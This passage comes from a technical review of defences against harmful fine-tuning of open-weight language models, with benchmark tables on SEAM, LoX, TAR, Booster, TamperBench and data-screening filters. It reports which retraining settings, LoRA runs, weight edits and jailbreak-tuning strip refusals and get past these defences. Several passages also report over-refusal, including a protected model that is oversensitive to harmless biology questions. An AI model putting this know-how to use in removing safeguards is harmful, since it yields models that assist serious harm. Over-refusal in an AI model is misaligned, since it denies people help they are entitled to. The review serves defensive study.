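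The size of the damage follows from the rule for conflicting gradients given earlier. If both gradients have length 2 and the cosine is −0.5, their dot product is −2, and a harmful step of size 0.01 raises the ordinary loss by about 0.02. If the gradients stayed opposed for a hundred such steps, the loss would rise by about 2, enough to make a model useless.

The other two terms support the trap. L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely, so retraining takes more steps and does more damage along the way. L_refuse trains the model on refusals written by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues avoid computing second derivatives by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights. SEAM used 4,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and 4,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

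In the main test, the attacker had full control of the weights and fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmful examples at five strengths. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 100, and four standard tests measured general ability. Over 20 repeats, an unprotected Llama 2 7B had average harmfulness scores between 47.3 and 80.4, while the protected model's average never exceeded 5.5. The protected model's general ability fell from about 51 to 47.9 under the weakest fine-tuning. Under the two strongest, it fell to about 26, which is close to guessing, and the model's replies were strings of disconnected short words.

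Unlike most work in this area, the study included models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The table gives harmfulness first and general ability second.

| Retraining strength | Qwen2.5 3B, unprotected | Qwen2.5 3B, SEAM | Llama 3.2 3B, unprotected | Llama 3.2 3B, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 / 60.1 | 6.9 / 59.3 | 26.4 / 54.8 | 6.0 / 51.0 |
| 1 (weakest) | 61.0 / 57.1 | 6.8 / 56.3 | 49.6 / 54.5 | 6.2 / 50.7 |
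| 2 | 75.1 / 57.1 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 74.6 / 54.3 | 7.2 / 47.2 |
| 3 | 78.9 / 52.3 | 7.5 / 46.6 | 78.9 / 52.0 | 6.5 / 45.5 |
| 4 | 77.3 / 53.1 | 52.5 / 25.7 | 77.4 / 50.0 | 17.5 / 40.4 |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.4 / 53.9 | 0.0 / 25.3 | 77.7 / 48.0 | 0.0 / 25.7 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general ability stays above 30. By this rule, SEAM failed in two of 20 combinations of newer models and retraining strengths, although they describe it as robust on every model. It failed on the 3-billion-parameter Llama at the fourth strength and on Llama 3.1 8B at the second, where harmfulness was 12.6 and general ability was 35.5. It also failed narrowly in an experiment where the retraining data covered kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training data. The weakest retraining gave Llama 2 a harmfulness score of 11.7 and left its general ability almost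 intact. In these cases, the protected model was still far less harmful than the unprotected one.

The loss of ordinary ability also varied by model. SEAM lowered Llama 2's score on the standard tests by less than one point and left it about as easy to fine-tune for four harmless tasks, but Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.3 before any attack. Over-refusal (declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) fell from 24% to 16% in Llama 2. In the SEAM paper's own timings, training with SEAM took about twice as long as with Vaccine, slightly longer than with TAR and less time than with RepNoise, though the methods ran for different numbers of steps.

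Most of the protection seems to come from the opposed gradients. When Wang and colleagues cut their weight, β, to a hundredth of its usual value, strong retraining gave Llama 2 a harmfulness score of 67.5 and left its general ability at 47.3. With the usual value, the same retraining destroyed the model.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a destroyed model, but using fifty times the computation of the original attack raised its general ability by barely a point. They conclude that recovery is impractical for a typical attacker. However, an attacker who has downloaded the weights can start again from the original file with gentler settings. Self-destruction therefore leaves the attacker with a useless model after a failed attempt but does not make the next attempt harder, so its value depends on how narrow the range of successful settings is. When the researchers tried slower and much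 longer retraining, one run reached a harmfulness score of 9.9 with general ability at 39.2, just inside their limit.

The results are more encouraging on a fine-tuning service, where the customer cannot keep changing the settings. When one-fifth of the uploaded data was harmful and the rest was ordinary, the protected Llama 2 scored 9.5 for harmfulness, compared with 76.6 for the unprotected one. The protected model kept its general ability in this test, so a customer who unknowingly uploaded harmful examples would still have received a working model.

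SEAM, a defence against retraining, offered no protection against an attack that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, without any training. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the original model. Further training on 500 more varied refusals lowered the rate to 36%, so varied refusals seem to help here as well.

*SDD* (2025) has the same goal but uses a simpler method. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written but unrelated answers. A question about making a weapon might get a good explanation of how bread rises. Someone who later retrains the model to answer such questions has to make those well-written answers less likely, and this is meant to lower the quality of its answers in general. The paper reports a marked decline in general ability after malicious fine-tuning and no effect on people with benign aims.

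*SDD* should be easier to apply than SEAM because it needs no simulated attack or comparison of gradients. But it changes the model's behavior for all users. If the model treated a harmless question as harmful, the user would get an irrelevant answer with no explanation, whereas an ordinary model would give an explicit refusal.

### Exaggerating the safety changes

Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, requires no further training at all. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take a model before and after safety training, subtract one set of weights from the other, and exaggerate the most important part of the difference:

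W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α × Proj_k(ΔW)

ΔW is the change that safety training made to a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this change into directions ordered by size, and Proj_k keeps only the k largest. With α at 1.25, those k directions become 2.25 times as strong as safety training left them, while the rest stay the same.

Perin and colleagues set k to the smallest number of directions needed to make the base model refuse as reliably as the safety-trained one. Six were enough for their main model, a Llama 2 7B they had trained with DPO on about 65,600 comparisons. They then fine-tuned this model with and without LoX and measured attack success on 100 harmful requests.

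| Later fine-tuning | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Ten examples that teach obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The first three rows cover benign fine-tuning, so LoX is one of the few defences here with direct evidence that it protects against accidental damage. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy in mathematics was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. The last row is much less certain than it looks, because it averages three runs in which the attack succeeded 12%, 38% and 77% of the time.

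Perin and colleagues mapped how attack success changes as the weights move and found the original model close to the edge of a safe region. LoX moved it to a flatter area further inside that region. Its weights can then change more before it starts to comply with harmful requests, as with the model in the earlier example that refused 99.99% of the time.

LoX worked less well when the original safety training was weaker. In a Llama 2 model safety-trained on about a third as many comparisons, LoX cut attack success from 47% to 13% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but raised it from 69.3% to 81.3% after fine-tuning on the obedience examples. LoX helped Mistral 7B in some tests, but reduced attack success only from 69% to 66% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Longer fine-tuning also weakened the protection. The most helpful Dolly-trained model with LoX complied with 33% of harmful requests, compared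 with 60% for its counterpart without LoX.

Exaggerating the safety changes also affects ordinary answers. Before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered Llama 2's helpfulness rating from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the model sometimes refused with just "No". Larger values of α produced nonsense, and one of the Mistral models broke down at the standard setting, so the researchers used a smaller value for it.

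Anyone with both versions of a model can apply LoX, including someone who downloads a base model and its chat version to adapt. But in most released models, the difference between the two versions reflects all of post-training, not just safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the largest directions in that difference mattered for both mathematics and harmful training. LoX may therefore work less cleanly on a typical released model than on the models Perin and colleagues safety-trained themselves.

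### How the choice of test affects the result

*Immunization against harmful fine tuning attacks* recommends treating the problem as a contest between attack and defence, as computer security does. A real attacker chooses a method after seeing the defence. In these studies, the defence's own authors chose the attack, its strength, and how to score the outcome. Each choice can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the authors are careful and honest.

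In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every defence resisted the weakest retraining, but most of the rival methods failed as the attack grew stronger. A study that tested only the weakest setting would have found them all effective. The Vaccine and Booster experiments assumed that a host controls the training run, which is reasonable for a fine-tuning service but gives little reassurance to someone publishing the weights. Independent tests have since found attacks that defeat some of these defences.

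The choice of attack data matters just as much. Booster and SEAM both trained on harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection, and mainly tested on other examples from it. SEAM's weaker result on unfamiliar kinds of harm suggests that using the same collection for both helps the defence, at least under gentle retraining.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Perin and colleagues counted only replies that received the worst of five ratings, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged a classifier's scores. Classifiers can misjudge the output of a model that has broken down, which may be why the nearly destroyed Qwen model in the SEAM table scored 52.5 for harmfulness. Akram and colleagues found that their keyword measure could rate a proper refusal as more harmful than a harmful answer, because refusals often mention the harmful thing requested.

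These methods may also work less well on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The *Booster* experiments used models of 7 to 9 billion, and LoX and the combined method have results only at 7 billion. The methods' settings do not carry over reliably even between models of similar size. Wang and colleagues searched for a new learning rate for each of the newer models, and Perin and colleagues had to weaken LoX for one version of Mistral.

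SEAM has the most relevant evidence for a developer about to release a model of around 3 billion parameters, and that evidence supports using the method as an extra obstacle alongside other safeguards. The developer would still need to test the protected model before release by retraining it on harmful data at several strengths. Both of SEAM's failures on the newer models happened at intermediate strengths, so testing only the gentlest and harshest retraining would have missed them.

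## Independent stress tests of protected models

The developers of these defences chose most of the attacks in their own tests. Since late 2024, other researchers have retrained protected models and found most of the protection weaker than the original papers reported.

### Retests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR on models released by the defences' developers. They used fine-tuning attacks, which both teams had claimed their defences could withstand.

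The original RepNoise experiment used the same order of retraining examples every time. Qi and colleagues ran it five more times with the order shuffled. Under two of the three training settings, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same retraining. The published result fell within the range of the new ones, so it was a real but favourable outcome.

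The TAR retest used a model from which the developers had tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. Before any retraining, the model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions, the same as guessing. The developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

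Repetition matters because an attacker needs only one success, and a single test will usually miss an attack that works one time in five.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently when the researchers replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library. A minor change to the training schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection came largely from instability in the first few steps of retraining, which would explain why these details mattered.

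The researchers got around the protection in an earlier release of TAR without retraining the model. Its score rose from about 25% to more than 45% when they put the questions in its usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person pick out the answers. The later release did not have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Averages can also hide a failure. The TAR paper reported the mean result over 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, and those two largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks left a model scoring 25% and the other two raised its score to 60%. The average would be 27.5%, which would suggest near-complete protection, but an attacker could use either of the two attacks that worked.

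### Claimed and measured resistance

A 2026 review by Casper and colleagues found that defences fail much sooner in other researchers' tests than their developers report. Developers often report resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In outside tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. Models protected by the longer-lasting methods tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

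Part of this gap comes from the units. A training step usually processes a batch of examples, so at 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps. Hossain and colleagues restate the developers' claims as thousands of steps, which makes the gap look wider than it does in the review's own wording.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), TAR's developers called it the first method to withstand their own rigorous attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, the developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the retests restored most of the lost score within 1,000. The abstract of the paper's published version claims resistance to only hundreds of steps.

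Even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps would be a modest obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### How TamperBench works

To make results like these comparable, Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench*, which runs the same tests on many models. Its main experiment covers 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models and others are post-trained. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, released by the developers of those defences.

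The benchmark has nine categories of tampering:

- Benign fine-tuning, either of all the weights or with LoRA (two categories).
- Harmful fine-tuning, again of all the weights or with LoRA (two categories).
- Harmful fine-tuning in a language other than English.
- Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts (three categories).
- An embedding attack, which alters the model's internal activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

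For each combination of model and type of fine-tuning, the researchers used a search program to try 40 sets of training settings, looking for the highest StrongREJECT score. They ran the embedding attack with only one set of settings because it takes much more computation.

They then applied the utility limit described earlier, discarding any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten possible answers per question.

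A model that starts at 45% must still score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search picked a version of Qwen3-8B whose score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

The researchers used 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. With that many questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the 10% limit is only approximate.

### Results for ordinary models

Every model reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 in at least one category while keeping most of its ability. Among the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

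Standard harmful fine-tuning worked almost as well as the most effective attack. One type of jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for harmful fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for harmful fine-tuning with LoRA. A defence that stopped only the most effective attack would therefore make little difference.

Benign fine-tuning also raised harm with little loss of ability. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score averaged 0.35 over the two benign categories. This is closer to an upper estimate of accidental damage than to a typical result, because the search here was also for the most harmful settings. The training text was also atypical because it came from books, while most people who adapt a model use instructions or task data.

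Post-training made a small difference, in opposite directions for the two main model families. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 and its base version 0.84. After tampering, the post-trained model refused slightly more often, and its harmful answers were less specific and convincing. Post-trained Llama models usually scored higher than their base versions. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers to harmful requests. The ability to follow instructions seems to survive tampering, which helps the attacker.

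For models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the clearest comparison comes from a second StrongREJECT judge. After tampering, the post-trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.74 and the base version scored 0.57. At 3 billion parameters, the post-trained version scored 0.78 and the base version 0.70. The order was reversed for Qwen3 at 1.7 billion, with 0.68 for the post-trained version and 0.72 for the base version.

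Smaller models can look more resistant than they are. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter base version, but the two refused almost equally often. Most of the difference came from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers.

Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, which used 30 combinations of settings per attack. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. After jailbreak-tuning, the larger Qwen model scored 0.88 and the smaller 0.89.

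### What the defences added

Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

TAR's defense greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before any attack, the model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss was due to formatting, because 22% of its replies didn't give an answer letter as required. But when a language model graded the content of the replies instead, the score rose only to 0.24. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability, and a model this weak is also less useful to an attacker.

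CRL trains a model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways so that it can't answer them in detail. It preserved the model's general ability and reduced the average harm from benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but under malicious attacks the average was 0.85, the same as with no defence. In a February 2026 summary on its page *Saad Hossain*, FAR.AI, a research organisation that helped build the benchmark, had described CRL (then called Triplet) as the strongest defence. The full results support using CRL against accidental damage but not against deliberate retraining. Two of the benchmark's authors also helped develop CRL, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

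Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings from the original papers where they worked. None reliably withstood the attacks:

| Defence | Result under malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harm within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Average harm cut from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two |
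| CTRL, Targeted Vaccine | Average harm still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell to 0.07–0.09 |

RSN-Tune retrains only the neurons that seem to matter for safety, and CTRL rewrites the training data into more predictable text.

A defence can fail because it was rebuilt incorrectly, so the researchers tested each one with a milder attack or an experiment from its original paper. Most showed at least some of the expected effect. Booster, for example, cut the StrongREJECT score of a fine-tuned Llama 2 from 0.18 to 0.03. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in either the rebuilt version or its developers' own code.

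It is less clear that the methods themselves caused the damage to general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's training data, without CTRL's rewriting step, harmed the model just as badly. Targeted Vaccine's published tests measured ability only after customers' fine-tuning, so the model may never have been meant for use before then. Better settings might avoid some of these losses, but they would still have to preserve the safeguards.

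### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked whether a defence keeps working if the attacker keeps training the model. They reviewed fifteen defences and found that each prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a disturbance of fixed size or a short simulated training run. Once training moves the weights beyond what the developer prepared for, the defences have no means of maintaining the protection.

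The researchers tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They put each protected model through the same harmful fine-tuning at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harm and general ability at 21 points in each run. The model was more harmful at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, and the average increase in StrongREJECT score was 0.372.

That total of 72 includes every increase, even the smallest, which was only 0.022. Comparison with an unprotected model is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B under the strongest training, the six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one scored 0.528. After three passes through the data, the defences made almost no difference. These scores are lower than those in *TamperBench* partly because the two studies used different judges and requests, so only comparisons within each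 study are reliable.

The attacker gained less from other combinations. The table shows four results under the strongest training. CTRAP is a self-destruction method. VAA trains the model to refuse while its weights are disturbed, with extra emphasis on the examples it handles worst.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
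| CTRAP on Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | at most 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success, with harmfulness scores at or below 0.069 in all three runs. But the protected model was much less capable before the attack, scoring 42.5% compared with 66.4% for ordinary Zephyr. VAA also protected Qwen3, but the model lost nearly half its ability during retraining. Retraining made Llama 2 with Vaccine both more harmful and more capable, which is the worst outcome for a defender.

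Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences could be due to chance. Zloczower and colleagues also note that three passes are still a limited attack, and they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer one.

### Defences built for a fine-tuning service

Many of these methods, including Vaccine and Booster, were built for a fine-tuning service where only a small share of the data is harmful. Full-strength attacks on downloaded models are a much harder test, and developers can fairly object that their methods were not built for it.

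Hossain and colleagues examined this objection with a weakened attack, a short LoRA run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. They searched for the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model, then tuned the settings of Booster and of a simplified TAR to resist it. They then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model, so that the defences couldn't succeed just by resisting one known set of attack settings.

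Tuned Booster cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, the best result in the benchmark's tests of rebuilt defences. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it cut harm only from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR reduced harm from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the researchers returned to the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, had a harm score of at least 0.82.

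The objection is therefore partly right, because a defence that is useless for open weights can still protect a service's customers from a few harmful examples in their data. But the strong result comes from one model, and the weakened attack was milder than some that the defences' developers had used. Only 2% of its data was harmful, and a host can't assume that uploads will contain so little. One test of Targeted Vaccine used five times that share.

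Even after tuning, Booster also made the model less capable for ordinary users. It lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 by 0.14 with its original settings and by 0.08 after tuning. The smaller loss is still nearly a fifth of the starting score, which is more than the benchmark allows an attack to cause. A host who wants to use Booster should tune it on the model being served, measure the model's ability before and after, and use other defenses alongside it.

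Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which threats a defence can handle, and compare this to the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that it can still be opened, and can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A defence for a fine-tuning service could carry a similar rating, such as resistance to a given share of harmful data over a given length of training.

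### Safeguards the tests leave out

*TamperBench* tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering, and left safeguards that keep harmful knowledge out of the model for later work. Its results therefore don't contradict the resistance that models trained on filtered data showed in *Deep Ignorance*. But the team that built those models also tested them, so this kind of safeguard still needs the independent testing that refusal training has had.

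Testing whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge would also require a different measure. The StrongREJECT judge doesn't check whether an answer would work, so a filtered model that had lost its refusals could invent a detailed but useless procedure and still receive a high score.

Qi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on unrelated text and testing it again to tell whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. TAR failed this check. Fine-tuning on harmless text that its developers had wanted the model to remember restored most of its score on the weapons-related questions, so the knowledge must still have been there. RepNoise failed a similar check, in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples brought back much of the model's harmful behaviour. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed when their developers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles.

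The independent fine-tuning tests described here included protected models only at sizes of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters therefore show how easily ordinary safeguards fail, but not whether an added defence would help. The tests also didn't include SEAM or LoX.

Models also face threats other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines three open-weight models, two of them with less than 2 billion parameters, and argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it, because manipulating its prompts or internal activations can take far fewer resources.

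## Experiments on screening fine-tuning data and adding safety examples

Those who adapt or host a model cannot rely on the developer's safety training to survive fine-tuning, but they can remove risky examples from the fine-tuning data and add safety examples. Most experiments on either approach used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the few results from models under 4 billion are identified below.

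### Provenance, duplicates and moderation

Screening starts with recording where each example came from and whether a person or a model wrote the answer. If the trained model is less safe, whoever fine-tuned it can then retrain it, leaving out one source at a time, to find the cause.

The next step is to remove duplicates. An example that appears five times has about five times the influence in each pass through the data, and a training example that also appears in the test set inflates the test results.

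A moderation model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, then estimates the chance that each request-and-answer pair is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 uploaded examples are harmful, and the moderation model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. The host would discard 90 harmful examples and 198 good ones, leaving 10 harmful ones in the data. A host should measure its actual detection and false-alarm rates on a labelled sample of its own customers' data.

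Moderation is much less useful for data that contains nothing openly harmful, because moderation scores poorly predict how an example will affect the model. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3 to rank examples from Dolly, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 rated safest. The attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from 12.8% to 66.8%, whereas 1,000 random Dolly examples raised it only to 37.0%. On Alpaca, the safest-rated examples led to a lower rate than random ones (18.8% versus 36.8%).

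### How harmless examples add up

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama 3's activations. After benign fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate, so the model could still tell them apart. But its general tendency to comply had grown. Each helpful answer in the training data slightly increases this tendency, including answers about cooking or history.

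Fine-tuning examples that each weaken refusal slightly can together weaken it a lot. If each of 10,000 fine-tuning examples lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.0005, the total shift is 5, which in the earlier example cut a model's refusals from 99% to 40%. No reviewer would notice anything wrong with any single fine-tuning example.

Some examples weaken a model's safety more than others, so screening could target those. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Luxi He and colleagues selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

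### Selecting examples by their effect on the model

He and colleagues' method needs a set of harmful requests, each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. It scores a training example by comparing gradients:

score = g · g_harm − g · g_safe

Here g is the example's gradient, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients for the harmful answers and the refusals. A high score means training on the example would move the model towards the harmful answers and away from the refusals. The adapter ranks the whole dataset by score and removes the highest-scoring examples.

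*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a weight for each example. It trains one copy of the model on safety data and the weighted task data, and another on the weighted task data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with safety, so SEAL lowers its weight. In the main experiments, SEAL saved memory by leaving out the second copy and lowering weights according to the first copy's loss. This may also penalise examples that are merely difficult.

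Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 112,000 examples, of which 22,000 were potentially unsafe, and kept the 80% it ranked highest. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, the resulting Llama 3 8B gave the better reply to harmful requests 69.3% of the time against a model trained on everything. The figure was 56.3% when a random fifth of the data was removed instead. On a harmless dataset, the same comparison gave 52.6% for SEAL and 53.5% for random removal. Random removal also matched SEAL on safety in a third experiment, where each kept only 20% of the data, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data.

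*DataShield* uses activations, which are cheaper to compute than gradients. It finds the direction v that separates compliant from refusing answers at one layer of the model, then scores each example by:

(h_target − h_original) · v

The two h terms are the average activations for the answer in the training data and for the answer the model would have given on its own. Zhang and colleagues estimate the second term from activations at the end of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to write an answer to every request.

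They compared five methods by removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The original model had an attack success rate of 11.0%. The last column shows how long each method took to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3 8B.

| Filter | Attack success, Alpaca | Attack success, Dolly | Ranking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 80.5% | – |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 58.3% | 78.8% | 6.5 hours |
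| He and colleagues (gradients) | 52.0% | 71.5% | 3.5 hours |
| SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% | 40 hours |
| LARF (activations) | 39.5% | 50.3% | 10 minutes |
| DataShield (activations) | 32.5% | 47.0% | 30 minutes |

Even the best filter left the model far less safe than it was before fine-tuning. The experiment also includes no results for random removal or for performance on ordinary tasks, so it can't show what someone fine-tuning the model loses by discarding a fifth of the data.

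### Screening for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters

Reddy and colleagues make both missing comparisons, and their main results come from models under 4 billion parameters. They reduced the computation needed for gradient scoring by compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They could then score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight data-centre graphics cards. The reference set consisted of 43,469 unsafe answers.

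They removed the top-scoring 20% of the data, trained three models on the rest, and tested them with jailbreaks that an algorithm had optimised for each model. For comparison, they also had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge the content and choose 20% to remove.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Content judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
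| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |

The filter removed about 188,000 examples, but scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine stayed about the same. Over-refusal also changed little from its already high rate of roughly 50% to 70%. Jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation also succeeded less often, but only by 3 to 7 points.

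Removing more data did not always lower the attack success rate. For Llama, the rate fell to 33.7% with 10% removed and 30.3% with 20%, then rose to 39.0% with 40%. The content judge did best with 10% removed, when the rate was 35.0%, close to the gradient filter's. Someone adapting a model who cannot compute gradients could reasonably start by using the content judge to remove 10%.

The filter also discarded many of the dataset's existing safety examples, including 39% of one main collection and 41% of the other. In the published samples, it removed a one-line apology and kept a longer refusal that suggested a legal alternative. Two samples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence against stock refusals. Anyone using such a filter should count the refusals that remain and compare models trained with and without the discarded ones.

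There is no simple rule for spotting risky examples by eye, and two studies found different correlations. Zhang and colleagues found that high-risk Dolly examples had longer answers and were more often open-ended questions or brainstorming. Reddy and colleagues found that removed examples were clearly shorter in six of eleven subsets and were often direct answers to simple coding or arithmetic problems.

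Gradients can also help trace a problem after training. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, gradient-based scores ranked an insecure example above a matched secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a Qwen model the figure was only 60.4%, too low to identify individual examples reliably.

### A defence against hidden harmful supervision

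Screening each example as a whole can miss harmful content within it, so a dataset that passes may still be unsafe. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore checked individual tokens during training instead.

Their method, DR-SFT, consults two fixed models: the original safe one and a copy whose safeguards the defender has removed. On harmless text, the two make similar predictions. On harmful text, the unsafe copy gives the next token a much higher probability. At the setting used in the main experiments, the training procedure multiplies each token's usual gradient by approximately:

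min(1, 2p_safe / (p_safe + p_unsafe))

If both models give a token the same probability, the weight is 1 and the model learns from it normally. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe copy 19%, the weight is 0.1. Unlike the loss that Qi and colleagues designed to protect early tokens, which depends on a token's position, this weight depends on how harmful the token appears to be.

The table shows attack success after ordinary fine-tuning and after DR-SFT, on data with hidden harmful content from two collections, A and B.

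| Model | Mathematics, A | Mathematics, B | Summarisation, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.2% → 1.3% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2% → 33.3% | 54.5% → 26.5% | 83.3% → 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5% → 42.0% | 59.7% → 19.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

DR-SFT lowered the compliance rate in all nine cases, but only two of the resulting rates are low enough to call the model safe. Task scores fell by at most 4.1 points, and Gemma's mathematics scores rose slightly. The method worked better on openly harmful data, where the three models' compliance rates were between 1.8% and 17.0%. After fine-tuning on harmless summaries, Llama 2's rate was 2.1% with DR-SFT and 22.1% without it, but the other two models still complied about 14% of the time with DR-SFT.

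An and colleagues note that the defence depends on the unsafe copy. If that copy never learned a certain kind of harm, the two models will not differ on it and the training procedure will let it through. The host also has to keep a deliberately unsafe model secure. DR-SFT is therefore an extra layer of defence for a fine-tuning service to use alongside moderation and testing.

### How many safety examples to add

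Adding safety examples to the task data is older and simpler than most of these filters. The standard reference is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024), which took about 2,500 questions from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers and paired them with safe replies from GPT-3.5. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier work found that a small amount of safety data makes a model much safer, but that more than 2,000 examples increase over-refusal.

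Shen and colleagues give 2% to 3% of the fine-tuning data as the recommended amount of safety examples. When they added this amount to their partly unsafe dataset, GPT-4 preferred Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests over those of a model trained without the safety examples 64.5% of the time. Also using SEAL's filter raised this to 77.3%, so the two approaches can complement each other.

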